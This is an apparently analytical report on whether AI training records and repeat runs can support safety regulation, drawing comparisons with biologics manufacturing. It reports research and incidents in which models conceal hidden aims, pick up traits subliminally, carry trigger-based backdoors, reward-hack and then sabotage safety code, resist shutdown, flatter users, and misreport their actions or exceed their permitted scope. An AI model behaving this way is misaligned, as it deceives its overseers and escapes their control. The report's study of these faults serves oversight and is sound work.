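| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99, not significant | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34, not significant | 1.00 |

Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed one with only one seed. Those three may have varied less between seeds than this suggests, because chance can easily put one result just above the significance threshold and another just below it. Still, a developer who had fine-tuned the Llama model once, with the first seed, would have found no clear evidence of the large problem that appeared with the second.

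The pattern is similar in reinforcement learning. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measured how far the model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The accuracy scheme gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness scheme gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages, 0.029 and 0.084, differ by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs span 0.18. Each of the six results was statistically significant for its own model, but three runs per scheme were too few to show which scheme was better.

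The seed doesn't always matter this much. *DACE* (2026) repeated its method of safety training three times on a model with seven billion weights and compared it with a rival method. The method's main safety advantages were 10 to 100 times as large as the variation between seeds. The paper treated some smaller differences in how well the models followed ordinary instructions as noise. If a recipe has a large effect on safety, the effect will probably appear with any seed. A regulator has more reason to worry about small margins, rare failures and properties that split runs into two groups.

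### How far small models are a guide

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry regulators. Larger models seem to vary less in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models' next-token predictions at many points in training. Models with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again towards the end, but the smaller ones never did.

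Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how quickly this kind of disagreement shrinks. If *N* is the number of weights, disagreement about the next token is roughly proportional to

*N*^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20.

A model 100 times larger would therefore keep 40% to 69% of the disagreement. If the trend continues, models with a trillion weights would keep 25% to 58% of the disagreement found at a billion weights. This improvement is slow, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for larger experiments to check whether the trend holds.

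Safety properties may not follow the trend. When Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment at smaller sizes, the correlation between models from different runs was 0.784 at 150 million weights and 0.770 at 300 million, compared with 0.814 at a billion. That range of sizes is too small to support any prediction about a model a thousand times larger. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models could be either more or less consistent across runs. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights learned the multiple-choice format in every run, on data that had split the smaller version into two groups. In the grammar experiment, networks with three layers all scored around 70%, and the split appeared only in larger networks, which had enough capacity to learn either rule properly.

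Repeating the initial training of one of the largest models would probably give similar average scores, but there is much less reason to expect the same weak points. Schreiber and Goldstein found that safety can depend on the seed even in a model with 70 billion weights, at least after fine-tuning. The published evidence does not show how often a full repeat of a leading developer's recipe would produce a model with a serious hidden fault.

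### What more runs would show

Cost is the main reason for this gap. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured how scores vary between ten training runs of a model with seven billion weights. Chang and colleagues report that each run took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Even small safety projects often can't afford repeats. *SHARD* (2026), which tested a safety training method on seven models, says that retraining them all with several seeds was beyond its budget. It instead sampled answers from the same trained models five times, and acknowledges that this is no substitute.

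A simple calculation shows what a developer would get for the money. Suppose it makes *n* independent runs of a recipe, tests each model thoroughly and finds that all of them conform. The true failure rate of the recipe is then, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Conforming runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
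| 299 | 1% |

One good model shows almost nothing about how often the recipe would produce a bad one. Even 28 good models, the number of old batches in the omalizumab comparison, would be consistent with a recipe that produces a bad model one time in ten. A developer can't repeat its largest training run 28 times, and even if it did, all good results would be a weak guarantee for a model that could do serious harm.

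The bound also assumes that the tests can detect a bad model. If they can't detect deception, 28 passes are no evidence about whether any of the models is deceptive. The developer also has to count every run, including abandoned ones. If it trains five models and reports only the three that pass, its record has the same flaw as the records of the polio vaccine makers, who submitted only the lots they wanted to release.

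Replicates are more useful for measuring an average. In the study by Chang and colleagues, an estimate of how often a recipe's models fail had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points with one model and 2.0 with three initial training runs. But three runs poorly estimate how much the models vary. If the results follow a normal curve, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the one calculated from three runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

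A developer could save money on replicate runs by sharing the early part of training. It would train one model halfway, make several copies and finish training each with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on small models that predict text one character at a time, separating the copies at several points in training, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that copies separated halfway disagree about 63% less than fully independent runs, and that copies separated after nine-tenths of training disagree about 82% less. Replicates made this way would therefore make a recipe look more consistent than it is. A developer could correct for this if the formula also held for large models, but nobody has tested it on them.

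Repeating only post-training has the same defect. In the jailbreak study, the initial run accounted for 32% of the variance in failure rates and post-training for 19%, so a developer that repeated only post-training would have seen less than two-fifths of the variation within a recipe. It would still learn something useful about the stage that most shapes refusals. Repeating the whole recipe on smaller models would capture both sources of variation, but the developer would then have to show that the small models vary in the same ways as the large one.

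### Making training repeatable

A developer might reply that training need not vary at all. Seeds and rounding cause the variation, and engineers can control both. They can record the seed, make the software add numbers in a fixed order and get the same weights every time.

Much of this is already possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software, built on work by Thinking Machines Lab, that makes a model give identical answers to identical prompts however busy the server is. Reinforcement learning would not be repeatable without this. The main drawback is that the model runs more slowly.

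An outside auditor has a harder task, because the auditor's hardware may round differently from the developer's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that the developer train with more digits than it needs and then round the results, which removes most small differences between machines. Some remain, because one processor might calculate 1.2349999 and another 1.2350001, which round to 1.23 and 1.24. The developer therefore records which way it rounded the borderline cases, and the auditor follows the record. If both have done the same training, they end with the same weights.

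Reproducing a model's weights would give a regulator better evidence than it has for any biologic. An inspector at an antibody plant can read that the tank stayed at 37 °C but can't run the batch again to check the record. An auditor who reproduces a model's weights has confirmed that the documented data, code and settings produce that model. If the developer had secretly added other data, the auditor would almost certainly get different weights.

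The method has practical limits. The auditor needs access to the recipe and the starting model, so all parties must trust the auditor. Training with extra digits is slower, and the rounding records take up a lot of storage, though the auditor never uses most of them. The paper leaves training across many machines to future work, although every large model depends on it. A full repeat would also take about as much computing as the original run, but an auditor could reduce this by repeating only a sample of the stretches between checkpoints.

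The larger difficulty is that an exact repeat does not count as a new run in the table. If a recipe produces an honest model nine times in ten, but the developer's seed happens to produce a deceptive one, every exact repeat will produce the same deceptive model. A hundred matching repeats still count as one run, so the upper bound on the recipe's failure rate stays at 95%.

An exact repeat also can't show how small changes in the recipe would affect the model. Drug companies investigate this during validation by running the process at the edges of its permitted ranges. AI developers change their recipes all the time, for example by removing duplicate documents or adding a month of recent text. Kwok and colleagues showed that even a trivial change near the beginning of training can send it down a different path. A developer with perfectly repeatable software could therefore change one file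 and get a model with different weak points.

A change near the end of initial training can matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued training one partly trained model in several versions, each on a different set of 500 million tokens, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. These tokens made up only about the last 1% of initial training. All the versions then had the same post-training. According to Chang and colleagues, the versions refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently by the end. The differing text evidently affected how well the refusals survived later training, which a test after the first stage would not have shown.

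To learn what a drug company learns from validation, a developer would have to deliberately vary the data, settings and seed, probably in smaller models, and measure safety each time. Repeatable software would help, because if two runs differ in only one respect, any difference between the models must stem from it. But a single pair of runs would not show that the change was harmful, since a new seed might have changed the model just as much, so the developer would need to train each version of the recipe with several seeds.

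## Whether training records reveal what testing misses

The record of one training run might expose a fault that tests on the resulting model missed, as in the invented example of the two models that refused to help with nerve agents. This could happen whether or not the recipe gives consistent models. Evidence that it happens in practice comes from a few experiments and incidents, nearly all since the start of 2025.

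This evidence can be sorted by whether the training record contained something unusual and whether tests on the finished model showed a problem. Records are most valuable when they contain a warning that the tests do not. If the tests find the fault first, the record may still help explain it, but a regulator could have stopped the model using the test results alone.

Training records are also easier to interpret once a problem is known. An investigator who knows that a model is dishonest can search its training record for a cause and will usually find a candidate, but an inspector who reads the record before anyone suspects dishonesty has to pick the same entry out of thousands of harmless ones.

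### Warnings in the record that tests missed

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden aim, first by training it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One was that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its aim. The finished model also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents.

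Four teams that knew none of this investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all worked out the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

Four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams' methods are better evidence, since searches of the training data turned up documents about the biases. But those teams also had the model's weights, and some used tools for analysing its internal activity, so the game does not isolate the data's contribution. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the organizers had planted it in documents that described it openly.

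Training data can also look harmless and still carry a fault. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except plain numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a misaligned model also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models.

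A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Near the starting weights, a small change *δ* in the weights shifts the model's output on an input *x* by about *J*(*x*)*δ*, where *J*(*x*) records how sensitive the output is to each weight. Let *δ* be the change that gave the first model its trait. One training step on that model's outputs, with squared error and a step size *η*, moves the copy by

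*η* Σ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*δ*.

Multiplying by *δ* gives the extent to which this movement is in the direction of the trait:

*η* Σ |*J*(*x*)*δ*|² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are about. Even lists of numbers work, as long as the two models respond to them at least slightly differently. The guarantee no longer holds for a model with different starting weights, because its sensitivities are different.

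An inspector who read the lists would find nothing wrong, but a record showing that they came from a misaligned model with the same starting weights as the new model would be a clear warning.

How widely this applies is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose the exact method the service uses. If LoRA is responsible, an inspector would need to know the fine-tuning method as well as the source of the data.

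In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a process deviation. Its reasoning models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and monitoring this text can reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's policy is not to grade the CoT during reinforcement learning (RL), because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to misbehave without writing down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found breaches of this policy in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how easily someone can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

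Redwood Research, an outside safety group that saw an early draft, describes the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Rewards from graders that could see the reasoning did not differ measurably from those of graders that could not. A monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score did not change.

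Redwood mostly accepts the conclusion but describes what this evidence could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader lowered its reward only then, the penalty would affect 15 in every million training episodes (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a very large run, those penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such evidence.

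The training record raised a concern that the test results alone would not have raised and that the tests could not settle. Redwood also points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a flaw could spread. If subliminal learning occurs in that kind of training, reading the outputs might not reveal the flaw.

A record is useful only if someone checks it. OpenAI discovered the breaches after releasing the models. Anthropic made a similar mistake while training Claude Mythos, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. One of those models, Opus 4.6, had also had some of its reasoning exposed by an earlier, smaller error, and Redwood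 argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then.

### A known change that passed the tests

OpenAI knew about the relevant change to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, before releasing it. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

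Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it four days later.

A better test might well have caught this fault, so the case is weak evidence that records can do something tests cannot. But the record could have helped OpenAI choose that test. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Anyone who knew this and saw a new reward based on users' ratings had good reason to measure sycophancy before release. This was probably the easiest to predict of the real incidents described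 here.

### Faults that were hard to foresee from the record

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a less predictable case, in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The paper attributes this finding to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, and says the data looked like ordinary post-training material. The connection emerged only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, but knowing the cause helped the company improve the post-training of Opus 4.8, which is a real benefit of keeping records.

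Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code followed a similar surprise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before publication had found such a result highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

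An inspector would probably have noticed the insecure code, but would have expected it to produce a model that writes insecure code. When Betley and colleagues kept the same code but had users request it for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. A summary of the recipe that mentioned only "insecure code" would have fit both the harmful dataset and the harmless one.

In another variant, the data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain trigger, and the model was misaligned only when the trigger appeared. A tester who did not know the trigger would almost certainly have missed the problem. Someone reading the data could have seen the trigger repeatedly and then tested the model with it.

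Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, also makes it hard to predict behaviour from a recipe. For example, a model might make a program exit before its tests can fail. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. Given a chance to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in tests resembling ordinary chats, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

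So a record of cheating would have been a useful warning, and chat tests would have been falsely reassuring. But the researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost constantly, while its final misalignment fell by 75–90%. One explanation is that training no longer taught the model to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

A log of scores and cheating rates would look much the same with and without this permission. Before the experiment, many inspectors would probably have judged the permissive instructions more dangerous. Like the rubber stopper suspected in the Eprex case, the instructions were a part of the process that few people would have treated as critical.

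OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the finished model. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

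OpenAI has not established that training against "laziness" caused the overreach. It had yet to investigate the root cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company could withhold the model without knowing the cause, but it plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it needs to know the cause to decide what to change. For now it intends to add reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. If it has misidentified the cause, this training could hide the fault from the tests without removing it.

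### Explaining a fault and predicting it

The cases differ in what the record contained, what the tests found and when anyone connected the two:

| Case | Training record | Tests on the finished model | When someone made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game | Documents describing the biases | The team with only prompts failed | During the audit of a planted fault |
| Subliminal learning | Plain numbers from an unsuitable source | The trait appeared when researchers looked for it | In a built experiment |
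| OpenAI's exposed reasoning | A breach of policy | No clear harm | Nobody has shown any harm to explain |
| GPT-4o update | A known new reward | Generally good, with some unease among testers | After release |
| Opus 4.7 business data | Ordinary-looking examples | The link to dishonesty was missed before release | After release |
| Insecure code | Bad code with no warning to users | Misalignment on unrelated questions | In a built experiment |
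| Reward hacking | Frequent cheating | Good in chats, bad in agent tasks | In a built experiment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Deception and overreach | OpenAI had yet to find the cause |

No one appears to have published a prediction of the fault in any of the released or withheld models before it emerged. OpenAI's policy on grading chains of thought came closest, because it was based on earlier evidence of the damage grading could do. But OpenAI found no clear sign of that damage in the models where it broke the policy.

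To test prediction directly, Ye and colleagues used an automated search to build sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers. They fine-tuned a small model on each set and kept the 6,575 sets that made a chosen behaviour more common. These covered eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it answered criticism with repetitive apologies.

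Machine-learning researchers then read examples from some of the sets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The study covered 64 sets, and 21 researchers passed an attention check. They named a behaviour the set produced in 63% of 168 attempts. Many sets produced several behaviours, so random guessing would have scored 50%. A leading language model scored 86%.

These figures overstate how much both the researchers and the language model learned from the data. About 67% of the sets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored about 67%. The language model also benefited from giving this answer often. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted is counted, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, against 12.5% for chance. The language model had clearly found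 useful information in the data, but the researchers had found little.

An inspector might do better on ordinary training data, because the search had favoured sets whose effects were hard for language models to predict, but would not have a list of eight possible faults to choose from. The effects were also not fully repeatable. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models, 72% of the sets had their effect in all five, compared with 53% of the sets that the automated readers found hardest. Some sets failed to reproduce their effect even when the researchers trained the original model on them again.

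Another approach measures how the training data affects a model's internal activity. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, pass the proposed training examples through the model without changing its weights and average the resulting activity. They then add this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions:

*ã* = *a* + *αh*.

Here *a* is the normal activity, *h* is the average over the training examples, and *α* sets the strength of the addition. The altered answers serve as a forecast of how the model will behave after real training. For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, the researchers used harmless-looking data built to create a preference for a particular animal, politician or place:

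| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed nearly all of the effect, and the one for New York got even the direction wrong. Neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge its content revealed any of the preferences, so the method did find information that these checks missed. But Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of values for *α* and reported the best result, and an inspector who did not know the outcome could not choose the value that way.

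The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method based on persona vectors, patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Developers can use them to flag individual training examples that are likely to shift a trait, including examples that ordinary content filters miss. The starting model matters as well as the new data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A useful record would therefore need to include a copy of the model from before each stage of training.

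### Effects that researchers chose in advance

Prediction works better when researchers design a training step to produce a particular safety property. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports removing text about dual-use biology, knowledge that could serve either medicine or weapons, from the initial training data. The resulting models showed little knowledge of the topics the researchers used as a proxy for biological weapons expertise, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

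This experiment supports the invented nerve-agent example. Filtering is limited because a user can still supply the missing text in a prompt. It also works better against dangerous knowledge than against dishonesty, because a developer can find and delete articles about a group of viruses but cannot simply delete everything that might teach a model to deceive.

A model trained on accounts of malicious AI may learn that AI is expected to behave that way, an idea that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying how much of the text discussed aligned or misaligned AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour more common, while extra documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score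 from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened but persisted after post-training.

This experiment is the strongest evidence here that a training record can predict a tendency, not just a lack of knowledge. The researchers hypothesized that one ingredient affected safety, varied its amount, and found that a safety measure moved in the direction they expected. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a leading model, which has far more weights and much longer post-training, and whose results may vary with the seed. But it gives inspectors a reason to check the training record for that ingredient before anyone has found a fault.

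### How well drug makers know their process

Drug companies know of many more links of this kind. For example, the enzyme that attaches galactose, one of an antibody's sugars, needs manganese to work well, so adding manganese to the growth medium tends to raise the amount of galactose on the antibody. A company can predict the direction of this change from the chemistry, then use its validation experiments to find a range of manganese levels that keeps galactose within its limits.

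For some attributes, scientists also know what the change does in the body. Antibodies without fucose, another sugar, bind more strongly to certain immune cells and often kill their targets more effectively. Companies have engineered cell lines to make such antibodies. The knowledge has gaps, as the Eprex case showed, but scientists have established links from conditions in the tank to attributes of the medicine, and from those attributes to effects on the patient.

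In AI, *Deep Ignorance* and the experiments by Tice and colleagues support the first of those steps for a few properties. The step from a measured property to harm in use is often less certain. For example, Redwood objected to the monitorability evidence, arguing that the score could stay constant while a model learned to conceal a particular kind of thought.

Drug companies also vary several conditions at once, because temperature and acidity may together have an effect that neither has alone. Testing every combination of three conditions at two settings each takes eight runs. The GPT-4o update suggests that AI developers need similar experiments, since changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. But five changes give 26 combinations of two or more (2⁵ − 5 − 1), and a developer would need to train each combination several times with different random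 seeds.

Inspectors may not need such detailed knowledge if they use the record only to decide what to test. In an invented example, 2% of the changes to a recipe are harmful, and inspectors flag 80% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones. About one flag in seven would be correct. If each flag led to an extra test, six unnecessary tests for every real fault would be reasonable. A flag on GPT-4o's new reward, for instance, could have led to a test for sycophancy. If each flag stopped a training run, the developer would stop six good runs for every bad one. No published study shows that inspectors could achieve even these error rates on a leading developer's records.

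## Whether evidence about one model can support the next

An inspector would mostly flag changes to a recipe that had already produced a model. A developer usually changes part of the recipe and hopes that the evidence about the old model still applies to the new one. A drug company that changes its growth medium hopes the same about the evidence for its product, and regulators devised comparability for that situation. Comparability may be the closest parallel between biologics and AI.

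Approving a training recipe would require measuring how much the models it produces vary, which takes more runs than anyone can afford. A comparability study needs only the old product, the new one and a description of what changed, all of which a developer has. The old model's weights also stay exactly as they were when the public used them, whereas a drug company's stored vials age and run out.

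Developers need a method like this because they change their models often. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could now improve models more frequently, "sometimes without major new training runs", and wanted evaluations that could keep up. Automated tests are fast enough to do so, but evidence such as months of public use accumulates too slowly.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on providers of the most capable models. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if they cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article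 *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers of "similarly safe" models need not publish summaries of their safety reports.

To rely on an earlier model in this way, the provider has to meet several conditions:

- The earlier model already complies with the Code, and the provider knows its design, abilities and safeguards well. In practice it is usually one of the provider's own models.
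- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that it should expect to increase the risk.

These conditions resemble ICH Q5E, which also calls for similar test results and enough knowledge to predict that the remaining differences are harmless. But the benchmarks mainly measure what a model can do. If a new model were equally capable but less honest, only the last condition would prevent the provider from relying on evidence about the earlier model, and only if the provider had looked for dishonesty.

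Benchmark scores can also understate ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarizes how the company complies with the Code, treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may draw out more. If testers drew out 90% of the old model's ability on some task but only 70% of the new one's, and the two scored the same, the new model would be nearly 30% more capable.

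A provider can't use the exemption for a flagship model that beats its predecessor on the relevant benchmarks. The exemption is more useful for a cheaper, smaller version or a minor update.

The EU also has to decide when a changed model counts as a different one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its original provider trains further is still the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned on unrelated questions by training it on only 6,000 examples of insecure code.

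Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a company can unintentionally make someone else's model riskier by modifying it. The company may not know enough about the original to notice, and the original developer can't foresee every modification. The modifying company is in much the same position as a biosimilar maker without access to the originator's records, but it has no established set of tests to make up for the missing information.

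### What the AI Act requires on paper

A comparison of two models is easier if their developer has written down how it made each one. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. (Some providers of open models are exempt, unless the model is among the most capable.) An annex lists the contents. On training, they include:

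- the methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them
- what the provider designed the model to optimize for
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- the computing power and time that training took.

Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Those that follow the Code keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years.

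This would reveal many changes to the training recipe. A new reward signal, for instance, changes what the model is optimized for, and the AI Office could ask why the developer made the change. But the annex doesn't mention abandoned runs, so a developer could fully describe the one model it released and omit four it discarded. US officials lacked the same kind of information about polio vaccine in 1955. The Act also doesn't require anyone to approve the training method.

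### Planned changes to medical devices

FDA has gone further for medical devices that contain AI. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes to a device and the tests they must pass. If a change follows the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices divides the plan into three parts.

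Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals and accepting images from a second brand of scanner. The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect the data and keep the test scans separate, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users. In the *impact assessment*, the company compares the software with and without each change, considers what could go wrong, and explains how the protocol would detect problems. Retraining on images from the new scanner might make the software worse on images from the old one, so the protocol has to include tests on both. The company must also consider the combined effect of the changes.

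The protocol might require the software to find at least 92% of bleeds. If the new version finds 380 of 400 in the test scans, its true rate is probably 93% or more, and it passes. If it finds 370, the estimate is 92.5%, but the true rate could easily be below 92%, so a careful protocol would hold the update back.

The 2022 law also guards against drift. FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that device has since changed under a plan, the applicant must compare its own device with the version FDA originally cleared. Wang and colleagues used Xolair as their comparator for the same reason.

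These plans closely resemble the ones FDA lets biologics companies agree in advance, and they show that a regulator can accept retrained AI models without starting again each time. They work because the device has a single intended use and doctors can establish whether a scan shows a bleed. A plan generally can't extend the device to a new use. The developer of a general chatbot could write a similar protocol for refusals of nerve-agent requests, because the right answer is clear. It would have trouble writing one for honesty in every conversation.

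FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar limit for AI models that companies use to produce evidence about medicines. It ties a model's credibility to a "context of use", meaning the model's particular role in answering a particular question. The company plans how to establish credibility for that role, carries out the plan and reports any deviations. Evidence that a model predicts a drug's blood levels well would not count as evidence that it can identify side effects in medical records.

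### Fixed models in medicine factories

European regulators have proposed a stricter approach to AI in medicine factories. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules and took comments until 7 October. The draft covers AI in tasks that affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability, such as a camera system that rejects vials containing particles.

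The draft would allow only static, deterministic models for these critical tasks. A static model doesn't keep learning during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. The draft would confine large language models to less critical tasks, with a qualified person responsible for checking their output. The company would have to test the model on data not used to develop it, and keep the test data from the people who train the model as far as possible. Before any change to the model, its surroundings or the material it inspects, the company would have to consider whether to test again and justify any decision not to.

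A device company with an approved plan can replace its model every few months, and FDA has agreed beforehand what evidence is enough. Under draft Annex 22, the factory freezes its model so that the original test results still apply. Freezing makes sense for vial inspection, where a model that worked last year will probably work this year. It would be hard to apply to general AI models, which developers replace largely because users want better ones.

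Determinism is also hard to achieve. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to each of 14 commercial AI services, repeating every request five times a day for two days. The models had to decide whether documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. Twelve services changed their verdict on at least one request, although neither the documents nor the named model had changed. One Google model's verdicts were the same all day, but a few differed the next day, so a one-day test would have wrongly found it stable.

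Suzuki, who works for a company that built a deterministic alternative, got identical answers from an open model by controlling how the server split up its sums. A regulator could therefore reasonably require determinism for some uses, but determinism doesn't show whether a model's test results still apply after retraining.

### Small runs before a large one

OpenAI has begun to use evidence from some training runs to decide whether to start others. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale, partly to gather "more evidence of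 alignment before proceeding". The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The August post does not give the size or results of the smaller runs.

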